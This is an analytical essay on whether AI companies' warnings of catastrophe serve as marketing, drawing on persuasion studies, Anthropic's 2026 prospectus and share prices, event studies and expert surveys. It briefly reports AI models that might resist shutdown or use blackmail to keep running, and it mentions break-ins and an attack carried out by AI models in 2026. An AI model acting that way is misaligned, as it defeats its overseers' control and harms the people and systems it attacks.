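Researchers have studied two-sided messages since the Second World War. In early 1945 the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. One gave only the arguments for a long war, and the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. Among men who had expected a short war, the two-sided talk moved a net 48 per cent towards its conclusion, compared with 36 per cent for the one-sided talk. Among men who already expected a long war, the net figures were 23 per cent for the two-sided talk and 52 per cent for the one-sided talk.

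The results of later experiments were more mixed. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, published a meta-analysis of about a hundred comparisons in 1999. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive. In advertisements, admitting a drawback without answering it made the seller more credible but did not reliably make the advertisement more persuasive.

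Olson's argument that speakers earn trust by admitting a weakness therefore has some experimental support, but the evidence is about credibility, not sales. When company leaders follow a warning with the usual argument that a careful developer should build AI, they are answering the objection they raised, which tends to work better than leaving it unanswered. Hovland's result also suggests that this approach would work better on people who are suspicious of AI than on enthusiasts.

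Advertising experiments typically test admissions of minor product weaknesses, such as a limited choice of colours, and none of them asked participants to weigh a product's benefits against the survival of humanity. Someone who hears an AI developer's warning might find the speaker very honest and still want the company shut down.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to hear an AI developer's warning of catastrophe and then measured how capable they thought its product was, or whether they would buy it or invest in the company. The closest match is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth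 was a Wired article that mentioned neither general AI nor existential risk. The aim was to test whether experts respond differently to different arguments for AI safety. None of the texts was a company's warning about its own technology.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Every participant would see the same product page for a model, with a price and some test results, and then read a news story. Each participant's story would quote one person, either the developer's chief executive, the head of a rival company, an employee who has just resigned, or an academic with no financial stake.

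| Statement in the news story | Who makes it | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral remarks about AI | All four speakers | How people judge the product without a warning |
| A warning of catastrophe | All four speakers | Whether a warning changes that judgement, and whether the speaker matters |
| Praise for the model | Chief executive only | Whether a warning works better than ordinary advertising |
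| The same warning, with the argument that a careful company should build AI first | Chief executive only | Whether answering the objection helps |
| An admission that the model often makes mistakes | Chief executive only | Whether people reward candour or only hints of power |

Researchers could measure perceived capability by asking participants to predict how many of 20 tasks the model would complete, and paying them for accuracy. They could measure willingness to buy by offering a real choice between cash and credit to use the model. They could also ask participants to divide an investment between the model's developer and several other companies, since Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) suggests that existential risk may even make an AI company more attractive to investors. Researchers should also ask whether participants would support a ban, because a warning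 could increase both sales and demand for strict laws.

The academic is there to separate the message from the messenger. The extra effect of hearing the warning from the company is:

(chief executive's warning − chief executive's neutral remarks) − (academic's warning − academic's neutral remarks)

As an invented example, suppose participants predict that the model will complete 12 tasks after neutral remarks from either speaker, 13 after the academic's warning and 14 after the chief executive's. The warning then adds one task to the prediction whoever gives it, and one more when it comes from the company. If the academic's warning had also raised the prediction to 14, warnings of catastrophe would still advertise AI, but a developer would gain nothing extra by giving them itself.

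Each of the 11 combinations would need about 700 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as those of the chatbot labels. The total, 7,700, is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Professional investors and corporate software buyers are much harder to find, so a smaller experiment with them could detect only large effects. The Dutch study of DVD covers is also a reason to make the materials realistic, because a warning that dominates a sparse page may have no effect on a normal one.

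Testing whether warnings divert institutions' attention would take a different experiment. For two months, researchers could send a weekly digest of AI companies' warnings to a randomly chosen half of a group of working editors, and other AI news to the rest. They could then give every editor ten story proposals, some about extinction and some about present harms, and ask them to pick four.

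## How investors and customers responded

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Less than a month later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, invested another $26 billion privately. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports orders worth more than $500 billion. That figure probably overstates demand, because investors often request more shares than they want in a popular offering, expecting to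 receive only part of their order.

Bristow and colleagues say that talk of extinction helps companies attract investment, among other benefits, because it supports the view that AI will be extremely powerful. Anthropic's share sale seems to fit this claim but is weak evidence for it, since the law required the company to list its risks and investors had plenty of other reasons to buy.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

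The risk factors section of a US share prospectus lists what could harm the investment. Anthropic's filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic wrote that AI models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running, and that models that help build their successors might pass on flaws that people would struggle to detect. It also wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Anthropic listed more routine risks too, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or meeting local opposition to data centres.

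A company that sells shares has to disclose the material risks, roughly those that a reasonable investor would care about. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if its registration document misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

If an AI accident caused Anthropic's shares to fall, its lawyers could defend the company by pointing to its written warning about such an accident. Under the American "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an optimistic forecast may not count as misleading if specific warnings came with it. Vague warnings help much less, so lawyers tend to write many specific ones. As an invented example, if an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening and failing to mention it would add $5 billion to the legal bill, the paragraph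 that mentions it is worth $50 million to the company, even if no investor reads it.

Amodei, the chief executive, had publicly agreed with an estimate of about 10 per cent for the chance of extinction. He talked about the danger so often that the lawyers had little choice but to include it in the prospectus, since omitting it would have invited a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

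The length of the risk section is weak evidence of marketing, because a company with no interest in publicity would probably have written something similar. SpaceX used far fewer pages, so Anthropic may have had some choice about length, though a company that makes nearly all its money from AI also has more AI risks to describe. An earlier draft, which leaked to the press, had 80 pages of risks out of 261, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. By the final version, the risk section had grown by 13 pages and the rest of the document by 61, which would be unexpected if Anthropic were padding the prospectus with warnings to attract attention.

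Critics of doom marketing have a stronger case against the founders' letter to shareholders than against the 93 pages that lawyers would have wanted anyway, because the founders had more freedom over what to put in the letter. The founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and said they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. They were calling AI powerful, admitting it could do harm and giving readers a reason to trust the company.

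### Why investors wanted the shares

Anthropic had no revenue from Claude when it launched the product commercially in early 2023. It took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at $2.5 billion, so sales had grown about thirteenfold in a year. Growth that fast would have attracted investors whatever the company sold.

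Anthropic also lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). It had promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing as well. People who bought the shares were betting that the company's growth would continue, and a belief that AI is extraordinarily powerful would make that bet more attractive. The warnings could have strengthened that belief, but so could Claude, which many of these investors' employees use.

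Some investors had other reasons to buy. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX told The Korea Times that part of the demand might come from a fear of missing a rare chance to own a leading AI company. Intropic, which analyses stock indexes, estimated that index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever is in their index, regardless of the chief executive's views on extinction.

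Adjusting for revenue would not fully settle the question. If the warnings had helped to win customers, revenue would already include that effect, and a comparison of companies with equal revenue would miss it.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests another way in which fear could raise the price of AI shares. An accountant who expects AI to take over accounting might buy shares in an AI company as insurance, because they would pay best if she lost her salary to AI. A warning about jobs could therefore push up the price even if buyers learned nothing new about the product's quality. Shares can't insure against extinction in the same way, because nobody would be alive to spend the payout. In the paper's model, the risk of extinction partly offsets the premium that investors pay for AI shares. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure why people bought Anthropic shares, but it is another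 reason to expect warnings about jobs to be better for business than warnings about extinction.

### The shares since the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34 per cent above the sale price, and fell to about $97 within half an hour. First-day jumps are common because banks often price new shares below what investors will pay. The shares then lost all their gains within a week and recovered them the following week.

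| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00, the sale price | |
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 per cent |
| 24 November | $79.42 at the day's low | AI shares had rallied the day before |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the day's low | |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Anthropic delayed its next model |
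| 1 December | $110.76 at the close | |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | American agencies played down a threat to encryption |

By 3 December, Anthropic's shares were 46 per cent above their sale price. The first-day index figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the 25 November low from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the latest close from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

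The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* attributes the November slump to a wider fall in technology shares, doubts about the cost of data centres and a price of about 40 times the past year's sales. It adds that cheaper rival models and sales by insiders could push the shares down further. Human extinction is not among the causes or risks it lists. Investors did discuss whether misbehaving models could limit AI companies' growth. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that such models raised the question of whether the companies "can scale".

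Analysts at the investment bank Baird, who recommended the shares, wrote that Anthropic embodied the boldest dreams and deepest fears. This supports the idea that some professionals see danger and promise as part of the same investment. But the analysts wrote their recommendations after the sale, and nobody has shown that the fears raised their price targets.

### How to measure a reaction

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a rise after a warning means little by itself. An event study is a method that estimates an announcement's effect on a share price by comparing the actual return with the expected one. Researchers usually take several months of prices from before the announcement and work out how the share normally moves with the market. They then calculate:

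abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it follows the market. For example, if a share has an α of 0.1 per cent and a β of 1.5, and the market rises 2 per cent on the day of a warning, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.1 per cent. If the share rises 5.1 per cent, the abnormal return is 2 per cent. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors were slow to react.

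*Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) uses three predictions of increasing complexity. The first is based on the share's own average return, the second on the market, and the third on five factors that include company size and profitability.

If the standard deviation of this share's daily abnormal returns is about 3 percentage points, its return would differ from the prediction by 2 points or more on about half of all ordinary days. An abnormal return of 2 per cent after one warning is therefore almost no evidence that investors responded to it. An average of 2 per cent over nine separate warnings would be just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even then, *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out that the method does not show that the event caused the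 abnormal return. If companies tend to issue warnings on the same days that they announce new customers, the new customers might explain the return.

### The jump on 30 November

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced that it would delay training its next model for safety. Amodei said the company would postpone the first stage of training from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values). He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also mentioned "costly delays" in launching models.

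A delay that costs money should normally lower a share price. Critics could say investors took the delay as a sign that the model was very powerful. But investors may have been relieved, because a more careful company is less likely to have an expensive accident or provoke a harsh law.

A third possibility is that investors were responding to a rumoured discovery and not to the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not yet confirmed them, but soon said that its models had found a way to solve mathematical problems related to advanced encryption. Baird also published its recommendation that Monday, AI shares were recovering generally, and MarketBeat says Anthropic was likely to join an index that many funds follow. Anthropic's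 shares had already gained more than 10 per cent in the previous two trading days, before Amodei announced anything.

An event study can't reveal much about this rise, because Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, far too few to establish how they normally move, and had swung wildly in that time. Three days later they rose another 8 per cent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that American agencies had by then said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. Because the shares also rose after this reassurance, it is harder to argue that the first rise was a reward for alarm.

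How much Anthropic sacrificed depends on whether the delay caused its shares to rise on 30 November. At the share count implied by CNA's figures, the rise added roughly $195 billion to the company's value. If the delay caused even a twentieth of that, it was worth nearly $10 billion to shareholders and may have paid for itself. If it caused none of the rise, Anthropic accepted a real cost in its second week as a public company.

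### What published studies have found

No published event study appears to measure how investors react to a doom warning, or to a restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview. Until November 2026 it would have been hard to do, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Their investors did, but those companies were too big to be useful. If a company worth $2 trillion owned a tenth of a laboratory worth $400 billion, and a warning raised the laboratory's value by 5 per cent, the owner would gain 0.1 per cent, which would vanish among ordinary daily movements. (These numbers are invented.)

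The nearest study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), concerns companies whose work AI might replace. It examines Anthropic's claims in early 2026 that its AI could modernise old business software, much of it written in the programming language COBOL. The study follows 31 companies, eight of which, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems. In the three trading days centred on 24 February, shares in those eight fell by an average of 6.4 per cent relative to a group of seven large software companies. Shares in banks, insurers and payment firms, which use old systems but don't sell these services, fell by 2.6 per cent.

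Investors took the claims seriously enough to sell shares in the companies most exposed to them. But all eight stocks fell in the same few days, so the result amounts to one event, and a more careful comparison that also accounted for each firm's exposure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper calls the analysis exploratory. Anthropic's claims were also ordinary advertising for a useful product, not warnings of catastrophe.

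On 5 March Anthropic published a report on AI and the labour market, which was closer to a warning about jobs. Shares in the eight service firms barely moved relative to those in the software companies, and shares in the financial firms fell by 3.1 per cent. Warnings and research from an AI company may therefore move other companies' shares, but this does not show whether they raise the AI company's own value.

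*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the three days around a release, shares that usually move with AI news outperformed those that don't by about 1.1 percentage points. For 36 releases by other developers, the gap was only about 0.3 points. Investors seem to respond to new abilities, and the leading models include some from Meta and DeepSeek, neither of which regularly warns about catastrophe. Comparing the releases that came with a prominent warning to those that didn't could show whether the warnings were associated with larger share movements, but with only 29 releases, only a large difference would show up.

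Bond prices offer another test of investors' expectations. People who expect AI to bring either extinction or limitless abundance have less reason to save, so they should lend less and interest rates should rise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) describes an earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term American interest rates instead fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, by a total of 1.5 percentage points. One interpretation is that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of "bliss or doom" by about three percentage points.

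Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download. Across 47 releases, interest rates fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the release of a typical closed model, rose by about as much around that of a typical open one, and hardly changed when he combined the two. OpenAI and Anthropic, which warn most, mainly release closed models. If bond investors had taken the warnings literally, rates should have risen when those companies released a stronger model. The evidence is noisy because many other things can move interest rates in the 15 trading days before and after a release, but it gives no sign that investors were preparing for catastrophe.

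Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk into categories and tested whether a company's exposure to each kind of news predicted its returns. Only exposure to the category labelled misinformation did so reliably. Shares that tended to rise with unexpected increases in such news earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that tended to fall. The largest peaks in the category came from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear the rules were. Shen could not test the fear most relevant to warnings of catastrophe, because the articles did not yield a usable measure for the category covering AI safety and system failures.

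### Consumers and business buyers

Axios argued in March 2026 that frightening talk about AI works as a pitch to investors and big business customers but not to consumers. Portraying AI as immensely powerful implies that only a few companies can build it safely, which gives investors a good reason to fund one of them. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a public backlash that could produce a "ban AI" movement by 2028, and that they did not know how to offer a more uplifting message. Their concern suggests that they did not see the warnings as successful advertising. Axios offered little evidence for its claim about investors beyond Anthropic's success in raising money.

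The effect on business customers is less clear. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic courts them by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and Amodei has said that customers sometimes notice its responsible practices. A bank might well prefer a safe product, meaning software that leaks less data and follows instructions. But a warning that the product could end civilisation might deter the bank's risk department, as might Anthropic's admission that it may be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe.

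More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic in the 12 months before its listing, according to MarketBeat. The warnings therefore did not drive away large buyers on a large scale. The figure doesn't reveal how many customers came because of Anthropic's reputation, how many wanted the best tool for writing code, or how many would have come sooner if Amodei had talked less about extinction. Most of Anthropic's revenue also depends on how much customers use its models, so sales can rise sharply without new customers.

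In summer 2026, break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tested Anthropic's reputation for safety. Its revenue from July to September was still about $17 billion, more than in the entire first half of the year. The news may have slowed sales, as one might expect if buyers had chosen Claude mainly for safety, but growth from other causes was far too strong for any slowdown to show. Buyers may also have compared Anthropic with OpenAI, which had a worse summer.

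Large organisations often score rival suppliers before choosing one, and their records of those scores would be better evidence. A researcher with access to a few hundred of these decisions could see how much weight buyers gave to safety, whether Anthropic scored higher on it, and how often that changed which supplier won. The researcher could also ask buyers who chose another supplier whether the warnings of catastrophe had put them off.

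### "Doom trolling"

Newport thinks companies should stop giving such warnings whether or not they attract customers. He calls the practice "doom trolling", and says he lost patience with it when Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a June 2026 report about AI improving itself. In the New York Times he called the warnings "morally indefensible". He argued that companies that believe their products might destroy the economy or the species should stop work at once and do everything they can to stop their competitors, and that companies that don't believe it are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

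The second half is hard to dispute, but the first half depends on what would happen if a worried company stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if they carry on and 12 per cent if they leave the work to less careful rivals. Stopping would then make things worse. If they instead think their participation speeds everyone up and raises the chance from 8 to 10 per cent, Newport is right and they should stop. He dismisses the companies' claim to be reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology, but his dilemma works only if that claim is false.

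His argument about money is stronger. Anthropic's seven co-founders together owned about 10 per cent of the company. That stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, so a 1 per cent rise in the shares makes them about $1.5 billion richer. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks just after the listing, The Straits Times reports. The founders can hardly expect the public to ignore these sums when they talk about how powerful their product is. But their stake also gives them a reason to avoid remarks that might lead to a ban.

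Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products by explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and saying they don't intend to cause existential damage. Anthropic could follow that advice in its advertising, but following it in a prospectus would be legally dangerous.

### OpenAI waits

OpenAI and Anthropic sent regulators confidential drafts of their listing documents in June 2026. Anthropic announced its draft on June 1 in a short notice that gave no price or number of shares and said it was not an offer to sell. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, citing safety, and the company now plans to go public in 2027.

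If danger reliably attracted investors, the months after the attack on Hugging Face would have been a good time for OpenAI to sell shares, because journalists worldwide were covering what its software had done. The postponement suggests that Altman saw the incidents as a problem to fix before he faced public shareholders. He also had ordinary reasons to wait, since markets were unsettled, private money was still available, and a delay would let OpenAI see what price Anthropic got. He seems to have been confident that buyers would still be there, as he told Semafor in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

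Anthropic's decision to proceed is no clearer a sign of what its leaders believe. It had good reason to sell shares whether or not they feared AI, because it needed enormous sums to pay for computing and its sales were growing at a rate that might not last.

OpenAI's prospectus should eventually allow a fairer comparison with Anthropic's than SpaceX's did. OpenAI runs a very similar business, and the same law will require it to describe its risks, including those its own agents exposed in 2026, but Altman now talks about extinction much less than Amodei does. If OpenAI's risk factors are about as long and as alarming as Anthropic's, the most likely explanation will be that lawyers shaped both.

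## Surveys of experts, employees and the public

The fear that AI could end humanity would look much more like a sales pitch if only people selling AI felt it. Scott Alexander, defending the companies on Astral Codex Ten, argued that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. His main evidence was a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads.

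### What 1,580 researchers answered

AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, well before the break-ins and warnings of 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The group received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

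The researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each answered one randomly assigned version of the question: the general one, one about people's inability to control advanced AI, or one limited to the next 100 years. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

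The average answer to the general question rose from the 16.2 per cent that Kestin and Soares report for 2023 to 18.3 per cent. The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds.

Hubinger estimated a chance above 10 per cent that AI kills everyone within ten years. The survey's questions covered the next century or set no deadline, and they counted disempowerment as well as death. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The survey therefore supports taking the danger seriously, but it does not support Hubinger's number.

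The survey also doesn't quite support Alexander's comparison between insiders and outsiders. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find respondents. This makes the survey a better guide to what outsiders think. But a brief search found no breakdown of the 2024 answers by employer. For 2023, AI Impacts says only that the industry and academic groups both had medians of at least 5 per cent, so the two medians could still differ widely.

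The researchers did not agree on a remedy either. Although 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, respondents were split over which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose faster progress, 34 per cent chose slower progress, and 29 per cent chose the current speed. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent. In late 2024, at least, a researcher who shared Amodei's worry was not especially likely to share his later wish to slow down.

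### Loaded questions and missing answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 edition after reading its questions. He told Scientific American ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task. Dietterich pointed out that not all AI researchers take this for granted, and thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

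His objection is strongest against those questions. The general question about extinction contains no such assumption, and a researcher who thinks the idea is nonsense can answer zero. But it does introduce the idea of extinction, without specifying how it would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it for that reason. He called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems.

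Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In an earlier study by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as a fatal lightning strike. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that somebody who meant a tiny fraction of a per cent would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 than 5. She is probably right that the median of 5% doesn't stand for something like one in a million. But the AI Impacts respondents were inconsistent on other subjects too. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of automating every occupation only by 2098, even though occupations are presumably made up of tasks.

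The more serious worry is that the 90 per cent who did not reply may hold different views from those who did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, discussed this problem online for the previous edition, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a reported share of 40 per cent would imply a true share of about 20. The same arithmetic for the newer survey, with its response rate rounded to 10 per cent, gives these results.

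| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among the rest | True share giving at least 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 14.9% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Three times | 19.8% | 6.6% | 26% |
| Five times | 29.6% | 5.9% | 17% |

Even in the last row, one researcher in six would give a probability of at least 10 per cent. That is far from a consensus, but too many researchers to call a fringe.

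Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is large. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, to give them a reason to answer whatever their views. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not drive many people away. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about smarter-than-human machines only a little or hardly at all had a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. Such people are unlikely to have joined the survey because they feared extinction.

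In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also found that most groups responded at similar rates. But women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate, and those who replied expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the danger, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's overall estimate.

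All these checks apply to the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate, and they may not hold equally well at 10 per cent. A smaller survey with a much higher response rate would be more informative than another large one. One participant in the online discussion suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying each $100.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected to AI Impacts' choice of whom to survey. The survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose members are the most likely to say that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. Including them might well lower the figures.

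### Experts worry more about other things

The AI Impacts respondents were more concerned about several familiar dangers than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information and 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with fewer than half about badly chosen goals.

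Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main worry in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Portfolio rightly says that this does not contradict the AI Impacts result, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about something else. The larger survey is apparently the one whose 4 per cent response rate Grace criticises in her FAQ, so non-response is a more serious weakness there than in the AI Impacts survey.

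In late 2025, 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries rated AI risks over three anonymous rounds, revising their ratings after reading one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a few very expensive cyberattacks would count as a catastrophe, which was defined as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

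Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

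After the alarm of September 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems and 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

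Independent experts disagree with AI executives most clearly about how fast AI will progress. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about AI over several years, expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. This supports critics who think the executives inflate what AI can do, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers have kept revising their own forecasts toward those of the executives. In 2016, AI Impacts respondents expected machines to reach an even chance of outperforming people at every task in 2061. Respondents in 2024 expected this in 2042.

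People without an obvious commercial stake share the worry in a weaker form. Many of them think a disaster on the scale of extinction is a real possibility, but fewer rank it as their top concern, and most expect to have more time.

### People who left, and people who signed

Several people have left their jobs to speak about the danger of AI, which can be a much greater sacrifice than spending a quarter of an hour on a survey. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and now campaigns about the danger. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

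Alexander cites both Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, as worried experts who had no tie to a major AI company. That is questionable for Hinton, who had just left one, so Bengio is the better example. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Evidently, having something to sell doesn't lead everyone in the field to warn of catastrophe.

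Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice. When he quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He wanted to be free to speak, and it is hard to see why he would risk the money unless he had something to say. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, probably gave up millions too, according to Astral Codex Ten.

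Coxon's case is a slightly weaker signal, because he lost the money by leaving, and people leave jobs for many reasons. He also gained publicity. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that his post claiming that AI's builders think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" had 24 million views within two days. But giving up several million dollars for a week of fame would be a very poor bargain for an engineer who didn't believe the claim.

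These departures are good evidence that the people who left were sincere, but much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. Coxon did, however, describe what he had heard from those executives. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reports him as saying that both companies play down the potential power of what they are building.

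If a company used fear to sell its products, as the simplest marketing theory holds, it would express more fear in public than in private. Coxon describes the opposite. His account agrees with what other insiders told Lovely, but it is still one man's impression of his colleagues. A company could also tone down its leaders' fears in public and still profit from the fears it did express.

Resignations are a biased sample as well. Newspapers report on researchers who leave out of fear, but rarely on those who leave because the work was dull. Former OpenAI employees also disagree about the danger. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer there, is a critic of the doomsday talk and doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Paul Christiano, who also left OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm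 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

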